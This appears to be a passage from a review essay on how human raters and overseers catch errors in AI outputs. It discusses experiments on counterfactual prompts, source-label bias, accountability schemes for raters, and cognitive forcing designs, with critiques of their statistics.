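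This is a serious limit for oversight, where the AI often knows more about the subject than the person checking it. Answer A's decisive flaw is that it leaves out the risk to blood pressure and the kidneys. A pharmacist would think of that risk with little prompting, but a rater who has never heard of it, and sees no mention of it, can't think of it however well the question is worded. That rater can list only the flaws a layperson would notice, and a fluent model produces few of those. The beginners in the coding experiment would face the same problem if a prompt asked them how the program might fail. Here answer B happens to supply the missing fact. Without a second answer, the rater has to get it from a reference work, a colleague, or perhaps a model that argues both sides.

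## Counterfactual questions

Researchers studying human oversight of AI ask at least three counterfactual questions, each of which changes a different fact. The examples below again use a model's estimate that a building project will take 14 weeks.

| Question | Example | What it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|
| What if part of the plan changed? | "What happens to the schedule if the permit arrives a month late?" | Automation bias: accepting a tidy plan without examining its steps |
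| What would have changed the AI's answer? | "How would the site have to differ for the model to say 25 weeks?" | Confirmation bias: looking only at evidence that supports the answer |
| What if somebody else had produced it? | "Would you accept 14 weeks if a contractor had said it?" | Source bias: judging work by who or what made it |

Automation bias is one form of source bias. The opposite form is marking work down because a machine produced it.

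The overseer has to answer the what-if and source questions. But software usually works out what would have changed the AI's answer and shows the overseer the result, so experiments on that question are more a test of a kind of explanation than of a prompt.

### What if a step fails?

Ghosh and colleagues tested the what-if question on 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a reorganised set of council minutes and a news summary. The plan for the review analysis contained a wrong step, the plan for the minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for the summary had irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including their errors. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback.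 The researchers then checked whether participants had identified the error in their feedback.

Fifty people answered the what-if question. Another 45 picked a step and said what the AI had assumed, either choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A further 59 did both tasks, and 60 had no prompt.

The what-if group missed the most errors and the assumptions group missed the fewest, a statistically significant difference (chi-squared 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt, so this result doesn't show that either prompt is better or worse than none. The assumptions group also made the fewest false rejections and the group with no prompt made the most, though these differences could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, looking for assumptions made people better at telling sound plans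 from faulty ones, not just stricter.

The p-value of 0.008 is probably too low. The reported effect size fits a test on 285 judgements, three from each of the 95 people in the two groups. Such a test treats every judgement as coming from a different person, but someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a mixed model, which accounts for repeated judgements by the same person and differences between people and tasks. Its estimates, given in an appendix, contradict the main results.

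| Prompt | Rank for accuracy in the main results | Adjusted accuracy in the appendix | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

In the model, the odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, this result means that the prompt that did best in the main results made people much less accurate. The paper still describes the two analyses as consistent.

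The most likely explanation is that the model's accuracy coding was reversed, so that inaccurate answers counted as accurate and vice versa. That would explain why the order of the four groups is reversed, and why people were less accurate on the faulty plans in the main results but more accurate on them in the model. It would also explain the surprising result that open-minded thinkers are less accurate than others in the model. With the coding corrected, people are more accurate with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt.

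But Ghosh and colleagues don't mention a coding mistake, and the appendix has another problem. It gives the p-value for the difference between the assumptions prompt and no prompt as 0.002 in one place and 0.33 in another. Correcting for all six possible comparisons can't explain the discrepancy, because it would raise 0.002 to about 0.012 at most. Until somebody reruns the analysis, we can't tell from this experiment whether looking for assumptions is better or worse than having no prompt. The result for the what-if question is clearer, because in both analyses its effect was too small to distinguish from no effect.

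The what-if question may have been poorly suited to the errors. Participants answered it about the step they thought most critical, but they could not pick a missing step, and few would pick an irrelevant one. So in two of the three faulty plans, the question probably drew their attention to steps that were fine.

The assumptions prompt was also tailored to each step, an advantage that has little to do with asking about assumptions. GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the plans, also wrote the suggested assumptions, whereas the what-if question came from a template. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, and the assumptions prompt led them back to a step where the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source document. Participants who got the what-if question often used it as a general reminder to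 check the plan's logic and didn't trace what would happen if the step failed.

According to the paper's abstract, participants found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions prompt, even though it worked less well. The ratings don't clearly support the claim about helpfulness, because the difference in ratings between the two prompts used alone wasn't significant. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if question. People who had both prompts gave the highest ratings, although having both didn't measurably reduce missed errors. A developer who chose a prompt by asking raters which one they found most helpful could easily choose a less effective one.

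### What would have changed the AI's answer?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the AI's output. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) gives an example in which an automated system has refused a bank customer's loan application: "if you had asked for $2k less, you would have received the loan." Software produces such an explanation by searching for a case that is as close as possible to the real one but gets a different decision.

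An overseer can use a counterfactual explanation to check whether the AI's reasoning is sensible. If a trivial change would have flipped the answer, the overseer has reason to doubt it. An ordinary explanation lists the features that most influenced the answer, so it mainly gives the overseer reasons to agree.

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested counterfactual explanations on seven therapists and ten people with no training in stroke care. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink. They judged how fully the patient could make the movement and whether the patient compensated, for example by leaning the trunk. After recording their own assessment, they saw the AI's score and could change their minds. In one condition, a chart showed the three features that had most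 influenced the score. In the other, they saw the same chart with counterfactual explanations, such as how much smaller the shoulder and elbow movements would have to be for the score to drop from full to limited movement.

The AI was wrong in five of the eight cases in each condition. Adding counterfactual explanations had these effects:

| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
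| Therapists | 11 fewer, out of 35 | 6 more, out of 21 |
| Untrained participants | 28 fewer, out of 50 | 4 more, out of 30 |

The untrained participants seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They accepted 56 percentage points fewer of the wrong outputs and rejected only 13 points more of the right ones. The therapists rejected 31 points more of the wrong outputs and 29 points more of the right ones, which looks more like general suspicion. With so few participants, the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

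At these rates, the explanations would make the therapists more accurate only if more than about 48% of the AI's outputs were wrong. For the untrained participants, the figure is about 19%. In the experiment, 62.5% were wrong, because Lee and Chew selected the cases to study reliance on bad advice. The AI did much better over the whole set of videos, with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 for range of movement and 0.79 for compensation. Therapists using it in a clinic would probably see too few errors to benefit from the explanations.

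Participants' trust in the system also fell, from 74 out of 100 with the chart alone to 45 with the counterfactual explanations. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the AI's actual success rate of 37.5%. The lower trust was therefore appropriate in this experiment, but it would be a mistake with a system that was right 90% of the time. The explanations also added about 18 seconds to each decision, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on the case. When the AI was wrong, participants' final assessments were worse on average than the ones they had made alone, whether or not they had seen the counterfactual explanations.

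A similar trade-off appeared when people checked factual claims with help from a language model. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ordinary explanations, which argue for one verdict, with contrastive ones, which give reasons why the claim could be true and why it could be false. The contrastive explanations made people more accurate when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. They also had no significant advantage over showing people retrieved evidence. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, accuracy was 56% with contrastive explanations and 54% with the evidence.

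Counterfactual explanations can also make people rely on an AI more. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw one changed version of the house that the AI would have priced differently, and others saw ranges of values that would have changed the price. The single example had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The ranges made estimates more accurate, and people who had seen them let the AI set the price more often in a later round. Relying on the AI was generally sensible, because people made larger errors on their own than when they followed it, so the experiment can't show whether ranges would help people catch an AI's mistakes. The extra reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

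Byrne's *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reviews experiments that tested whether counterfactual explanations help people understand an AI. In a typical experiment, participants see a series of cases, each with the AI's decision and an explanation, and then predict its decisions in new cases. People tend to rate counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, which say that one thing happened because of another. But both improve their predictions by about the same amount.

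Counterfactual explanations can be more persuasive than causal ones. In experiments by Byrne and colleagues, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people strongly prefer one option, and which one depends on whether the wording mentions lives saved or lives lost. When an AI recommended the option participants had turned down, between a fifth and a quarter switched to it. When the AI added that outcomes in earlier cases would have been worse under their choice, between a third and nearly a half switched. A matching causal explanation had no such effect.

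Both programmes save 200 people on average, so switching was neither a mistake nor an improvement. But an explanation that makes people more willing to follow an AI when there is no right answer could also make them follow it when it is wrong. The risk may be greater when the explanation is given in conversation. *Show Me How* (2025) gave non-experts counterfactual explanations through a chatbot, and they seemed inclined to trust it too much, although the study did not measure over-reliance directly.

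People can also persuade themselves. In other experiments that Byrne describes, which did not involve AI, participants rated immoral acts, such as an airline passenger demanding that a Muslim passenger move to another seat, at about 5 to 10 on a scale where 100 meant definitely acceptable. They then completed the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…" and rated the act again at about 45 to 50. The change took no more than twenty seconds. Participants were told to take the imagined circumstances into account in the second rating, which explains some of the change. Still, a rater deciding whether an output is harmful should probably not start by imagining circumstances in which it would be fine.

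### What if somebody else had produced it?

Raters may accept an answer from an AI that they would have questioned from a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher marked one piece of student work that came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Half of the teachers read that the suggestion came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI grading system.

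Teachers saw a list of which of the five parts of the student's answer were correct. In the harsh version, four parts were correct and the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, one part was correct and it deserved 2. Teachers could work out the fair mark from the list, so the experiment tested whether they would overrule a visible mistake, not whether they could find a hidden one.

| | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
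|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (deserved 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (p = 0.003) |
| Lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (p = 0.69) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues describe the remaining error as 22% larger, based on a difference adjusted for characteristics such as age and experience. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.2 points, or about 14%. They found no significant effect of the label for lenient marks, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of all the teachers together did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

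Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. Their statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to teachers' views of the grader's ability. But teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so their marks may have influenced the ratings.

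A source-swap question could address this bias. A teacher about to leave the 5 unchanged might read, "Would you let this mark stand if a colleague had given it?" The teacher might then remember that colleagues are sometimes too strict, look at the list again and notice that four of the five parts are correct. But nobody in the experiment answered such a question. Each teacher saw only one label, and people may be poor at guessing how they would have reacted to the other.

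Even a counterfactual question that worked perfectly would have a limited effect. It would make teachers who saw the AI's harsh mark as accurate as those who saw a colleague's, and the marks of that second group were still off by 1.38 points on average. The label accounts for less than a fifth of the error, and the rest presumably has other causes, such as anchoring on the 5.

A source-swap question could also make judgments worse, because people sometimes trust human work too much. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof that something is right. Everyone rated comments from the same collection, but the label saying who wrote them varied by group. On a scale from 1 to 5, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written,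 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Ratings of sound comments were similar whatever the label.

The human label therefore made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. If raters in the AI group had asked whether they would accept the comment from a person, they might have been less critical. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers judging literary style also favoured work labelled as human. They chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were accurate, but 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped them.

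Whoever writes the question therefore has to know the direction of the bias, which may differ between tasks and between raters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as the AI's if they had a favourable attitude to AI, or if the correction took extra effort. A source-swap question might counteract the effect of the attitude, but it would not reduce the effort of making the correction.

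Where possible, hiding the source is simpler than asking raters to imagine a different one. Raters who compare two outputs don't need to know which model or person wrote them. Overseers usually know when they are checking an AI's work, so the source-swap question may still be worth testing with them. The Greek experiment could test it with small changes. Half of the teachers would answer the question before giving their mark, and some of the suggested marks would be correct. Every suggested mark in the original was wrong, so it couldn't have shown whether greater suspicion of the AI leads teachers to change correct ones.

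## Accountability for one's judgements

An accountability prompt tells overseers only that someone will ask for their reasons, whereas consider-the-opposite prompts and counterfactual questions give them something specific to think about. In the earlier example, raters learn that they will explain two randomly chosen labels to a senior reviewer, but they get no hint about what might be wrong with either answer. The person writing the prompt therefore doesn't need to know which way the raters are biased. Whether the prompt helps depends largely on who the reviewer is and when the rater hears about the review.

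### Preparing for objections

Suppose the rater with the ibuprofen question leans towards answer A, the long and reassuring one, and expects to explain the choice to a stranger. The rater doesn't know what the stranger will object to, and so has to think through the likely objections, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. One objection is that answer B mentions a kidney risk that A leaves out. If the rater has no good reply, they may change the label.

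Early experiments on accountability were encouraging. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, summarise several in which people expected to justify their views. When judging a legal case, they no longer gave extra weight to the evidence they had read first. They also allowed more for circumstances when judging why somebody had acted as they did. When they predicted how others had answered a personality test, they were less overconfident and more accurate.

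Later work made the picture less rosy. In an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." The standard account of when it does help comes from a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically under these conditions:

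- They learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. Once they have an opinion, they can use the same effort to defend it.
- They don't know the audience's views. If they do, agreeing with the audience is easier than examining the evidence.
- The audience wants accuracy. An audience that rewarded funny explanations would get jokes, as Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out.
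- The audience cares about how people reached their judgement, and not only about the result. People can control their method even when the result depends partly on luck, so they have less reason to be anxious or defensive.
- The audience is reasonably well informed. A plausible story would satisfy an ignorant one.
- The audience has a legitimate reason to ask. People who think it has none may assert their views more strongly or stop trying.

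Raters may need to be told they are accountable earlier than the first condition suggests. Tetlock reports in *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice* that accountability helped only when people heard about it before they saw the evidence. If an experiment shows the evidence only once, people who read it carelessly can't go back and reread it. A rater comparing two answers can reread them, but may not bother when there are forty pairs to label.

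### Conforming and digging in

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the first two conditions together. They asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to stay confidential. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating their position, and the other half wrote them down afterwards.

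The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A one-sided argument scored 1, and a text that recognised two sides without connecting them scored 3. Positions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

| Whom they expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first |
|---|---|---|---|
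| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Somebody with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and didn't know their audience's views, produced the most complex thoughts. Those who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them. Among people who had already stated a position, accountability made their thoughts simpler, because they spent their effort justifying that position.

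The gain in complexity was only half a point, and the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether anybody judged better. But its design matters for rating forms. The people who stated their position first knew in advance that they would have to justify it. Knowing this did not help, since they had little chance to think before they committed themselves. Many rating forms could reproduce this arrangement by asking for a choice between A and B and then providing a box for the reasons. It would be easy to put the box before the choice.

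Moving the box could also backfire. Participants shifted their views towards those of a known audience only when they had time to think first. This suggests that they worked at conforming by imagining how the other person saw the issue, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be a lazy, almost automatic response. A rater who knows the reviewer's tastes and has to write notes before choosing may use the notes to work out what the reviewer would say.

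Conformity also occurs among professionals. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to rely on the most accurate information, and it could make them favour information acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

### Giving weight to irrelevant details

Accountability can make people think harder about the wrong things. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information on a judgement.

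The researchers asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants learned only his study hours. Others also learned facts that earlier volunteers had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Half of the participants expected an interview about how they had used the information, and the rest expected complete confidentiality.

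The average grade at the university was about 3.0, and the table shows how far the predictions were from it.

| | Hours of study only | With irrelevant facts | Share of the distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |

When given the irrelevant facts, accountable students almost ignored the hours of study. The result was nearly the same in a second task, where participants judged how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient had abused a child. Irrelevant facts moved judgements 38% of the way to the midpoint among participants who were not accountable, and again 82% among those who were.

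Fear of criticism can't be the whole explanation for why accountable people might retreat to the middle of the scale. When Tetlock and Boettger gave some participants further relevant facts that pointed the same way as the hours of study, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others, 0.78 from the average compared with 0.67. Their notes suggest a better explanation, which is that they tried hard to find a meaning in every fact. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial.

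This may not have been a mistake, because people normally assume that anyone who gives them a fact has a reason for doing so. The researchers had told participants that the information might not be useful, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The effect of accountability may also be smaller among professionals. According to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), earlier studies of auditors found a dilution effect that accountability did not change. Auditors expect somebody to review their work anyway, and may have learned which details to ignore.

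AI outputs contain many details that are easy to mention but have little to do with quality. The rater who prefers answer A can truthfully tell a reviewer that it is well organised, has a reassuring tone and considers several angles, but none of this bears on whether the drugs are safe together. If raters behave like the students, asking them to justify their judgements could give such details more weight and so reduce sensitivity. This is a guess about raters, because the grade experiment did not involve AI, but it is a reason to ask them for the fact that decided their judgement instead of a full account of their thinking.

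### Answering for the method or for the result

Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgement, and outcome accountability means answering for whether it was right. An overseer who checks code might have to explain which unusual inputs they tried, or a supervisor might judge the overseer only by how many defects turn up after the code is in use.

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability, and so do many laboratory experiments. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) cite studies in which process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into failing projects and more realistic in their confidence. But Patil and colleagues doubt that the comparisons were fair. People in the process groups usually didn't know what the evaluator considered a good method, so they had to find one that anybody could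 accept, whereas people in the outcome groups often knew the standard. The process groups also tended to expect an interview about their thinking, which may have felt like a sign of respect, while some outcome groups just got a bonus for good results. In a real organisation, employees usually know which procedures their managers like, so process accountability may lead them to follow those procedures even when they are bad.

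Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds over ten months in a forecasting tournament. Their 1,850 participants predicted political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. All received the same 90 minutes of training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three schemes.

The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy. The process group received a monthly score out of 100, half based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half on ratings of their written reasons. A third group was accountable for both process and outcome.

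The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecast that gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored 0.277, the mixed group's 0.297 and the process group's 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over time, perhaps because people who were accountable only for results were freer to try different approaches and keep the ones that worked. However, the process group's explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts.

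A further comparison gives weaker evidence that accountability itself improved accuracy. People who were not accountable scored 0.411, while an outcome-accountable group on the same platform scored 0.282. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these groups were poorly matched and that only the outcome-accountable group had training. Training probably doesn't explain the difference, since outcome-accountable forecasters without it did just as well elsewhere in the study. But the people who were not accountable also received no feedback on their forecasts, and feedback alone might have improved the other group's accuracy.

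Outcome accountability worked in the tournament because every question had an answer within months. Some oversight judgements can also be checked against later events. For example, a defect in a billing program will eventually show up in customers' accounts. Most preference labels can't be checked this way, so a developer can use outcome accountability only on pairs where it already knows which answer is better. For the rest, it has to judge raters by their reasons.

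### Accountability in a simulated cockpit

The most relevant older experiments gave people advice from a machine, though only a simple alarm system. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the flight task that this research group used. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and several gauges. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

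The 80 students in this version were not part of any accountability scheme, so their results show how strong automation bias was without one. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall than students without it.

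Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, then added accountability to a task of this kind. One group of students had to answer for their overall performance, one for the accuracy of their decisions, one for how quickly they responded and one for how well they tracked the target. A fifth group was not accountable. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer events that the aid had not announced. The researchers attributed the missed events to lapses in vigilance. They thought students followed wrong advice partly because they did not check it and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their own.

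An accountability prompt therefore has to specify the right thing for raters to be accountable for. If a company tells its raters they will answer for quality but contacts them only when they are slow, it has made them accountable for speed.

Accountability was also more likely to work in the cockpit, because the correct answer was always on the screen and a student who made the effort to look would find it. Extra effort helps less when an overseer reads a medical answer closely and still can't tell whether it is right.

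In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise linked the benefit to whether people saw themselves as accountable. The pilots may have already felt a sense of responsibility from their job that a researcher's instruction could not increase. Or careful pilots may be more likely both to check instruments and to say that they feel accountable. The finding about felt accountability came from an analysis after the fact, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

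More recently, Li and Fan, in *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, gave participants an incentive to identify and correct an algorithm's biased predictions. Compared with a control group in their first study, this reduced bias without making the predictions less accurate. Their second study compared it with an incentive for accuracy. The incentive to correct bias had a greater advantage among participants with a high need for cognition.

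This was a reward, not a demand for reasons, so it tests only part of what an accountability prompt does. Unlike the prizes that failed to reduce anchoring in the older experiments, it specified which kind of error to look for. The incentive for accuracy is closer to those prizes. The result suggests that telling people they will have to explain how they checked for bias might help more than telling them they will have to explain their decision, at least among people who like thinking hard.

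### A rater scored on agreement

Suppose a company scores its raters on how often their labels match those of a lead reviewer, and gives less work to raters with low scores. Each week the raters see where they differed from the lead reviewer. After a month, the rater with the ibuprofen question has noticed that the lead reviewer likes long, thorough-looking answers. The rater suspects that B is better but expects the lead reviewer to choose A, and so labels A better.

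The scheme looks reasonable at first. Assume that every pair has a better answer and that the lead reviewer picks it 80% of the time. A good rater who works independently and picks it 85% of the time will agree with the lead reviewer on

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%

of the pairs. The first product covers pairs that both get right, and the second covers pairs that both get wrong. A poor rater who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. So as long as raters ignore the score, it ranks them correctly.

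A rater can reach 100% agreement with the lead reviewer by learning to predict the reviewer's judgements, but will then be right 80% of the time instead of 85%. The company loses more accuracy if it collects several labels for each pair. With three independent raters who are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all three have learned to copy the lead reviewer, the majority is right 80% of the time, because the two extra labels the company paid for add no information.

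Scoring raters against their colleagues has the same problem, but less obviously. The audience's views can seem unknown because a rater doesn't know what the others chose for a particular pair. But nobody will raise objections that the rater could prepare for, and the only way to earn a higher score is to guess what most people will choose. If most people fall for fluent answers, the rater will score higher by choosing the fluent one too.

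The scheme would have to change in several ways to meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

| Condition | Scored on agreement | Changed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable before forming an opinion | Raters know the rule, but may choose before they think | Raters hear about the review before they read the pair, and write notes before they choose |
| Audience's views unknown | Weekly feedback teaches raters the lead reviewer's tastes | Reviewers come from a changing pool and don't reveal their own choices |
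| Audience wants accuracy | A match counts even when the lead reviewer is wrong | Some pairs have a verified answer, and the score uses only those |
| Audience cares about the process | Only the label counts | Reviewers assess the reasons for a few labels from each batch |
| Audience is well informed | One person reviews every subject | Somebody with medical training reviews medical pairs |
| Audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Raters may see the score as a way to cut their pay | The company explains the purpose and lets raters dispute a review |

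The forecasting tournament offers a model for reviewing overseers' reasons. Chang and colleagues removed the forecasters' names and probability estimates from their explanations, then had about 11 trained raters, who were not competing with the forecasters, rate each one. A company could hardly afford 11 reviewers for every label, but it could manage one or two for a small random sample. Hiding the label would be harder than hiding a probability, because a note about what answer A leaves out mostly reveals which answer the overseer chose.

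The wording also matters. Patil and colleagues describe how a few words can turn a friendly question into an interrogation, as when "help us to understand why you see things as you do" becomes "justify/defend your views". A prompt for the changed scheme could read: "Before you choose, note the most important fact that each answer gets right or wrong. A reviewer may ask how you checked it." Asking for one important fact is also meant to limit dilution, though only an experiment could show whether it does. Reviewers would have to give no credit for remarks about tone or layout.

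The verified pairs bring back outcome accountability, which tempts people to improve their scores without judging better. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss this problem for intelligence analysts, whose managers could raise accuracy scores by having them make more easy predictions. They also describe managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses if profits rose each year, and shifted the timing of shipments to make sure they did. Raters who can skip pairs might skip the difficult ones. In a checking job, a score that counts only missed errors would encourage overseers to reject anything doubtful. The verified items therefore have to include plenty of correct outputs, and the score has to count false rejections too.

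Tetlock and Mellers warn that process reviews can also go wrong, by becoming a ritual that impresses superiors. Raters may learn which phrases reviewers like and paste them into every note. The verified pairs offer some protection because they reveal raters whose notes read well but whose labels are often wrong.

For some labels, the aim is to match the lead reviewer. If a developer decides its model should refuse a certain kind of request, and the lead reviewer speaks for the developer, a rater who disagrees is applying the wrong rule. An agreement score then measures whether raters apply the developer's rule. The ibuprofen pair is different because the lead reviewer can be wrong about the kidneys. A company that mixes both kinds of pair in one queue should tell raters which kind each one is, and count agreement only for the first kind.

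## Answering first, delays and warnings

Most experiments on over-reliance have tested simpler measures than the three prompts. Researchers have people answer before they see the AI's advice, delay the advice, or warn people that it may be wrong. These measures give people time or a reason to doubt the advice, but usually nothing specific to think about. Because the people in these experiments were using AI advice, the results are a baseline that a debiasing prompt has to improve on.

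### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors make many wrong diagnoses despite knowing the disease. One remedy is to teach doctors about biases. Another is to build a step into the decision, such as a checklist, a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or an instruction to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that these steps improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

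They thought the same approach might work for AI advice. In their view, people rarely examine each recommendation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Explanations may not help, because people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

To test this, they showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for 75% of the meals. For the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

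Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

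Each participant tried two designs. The table shows how well they did at picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation only | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people with forcing found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who used the AI without it. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, and no group came near the AI's 75%, which participants could have matched by accepting every suggestion.

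Overall accuracy barely changed, probably because people in the forcing designs rejected more right suggestions as well as more wrong ones. The last row shows this, and can be calculated from the first two given that the AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals. The five-point difference comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing makes people more accurate only when more than about 21% of the AI's suggestions are wrong.

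On the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that wasn't significant. They did get more of these decisions right with forcing (9% compared with 3%).

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there was no evidence that answering first helped more than a 30-second wait. This is a problem for research on debiasing prompts, because answering a prompt also takes time. To show that a question does more than a pause, an experiment needs a group that waits equally long without a question.

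### Who gains from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues report that people least liked the designs that worked best, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. However, they didn't find the task any harder, and they didn't like or trust the forcing designs significantly less.

The evidence for a trade-off between how effective a design is and how much people like it is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted their system more performed worse. This may be because effective designs are unpleasant, or because trusting people follow wrong advice in any design.

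The researchers also used four questions to measure need for cognition, the liking for effortful thought, and split the participants at the median.

| When the AI was wrong | Explanation only | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition, right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition, right ingredient removed | 9% | 26% |
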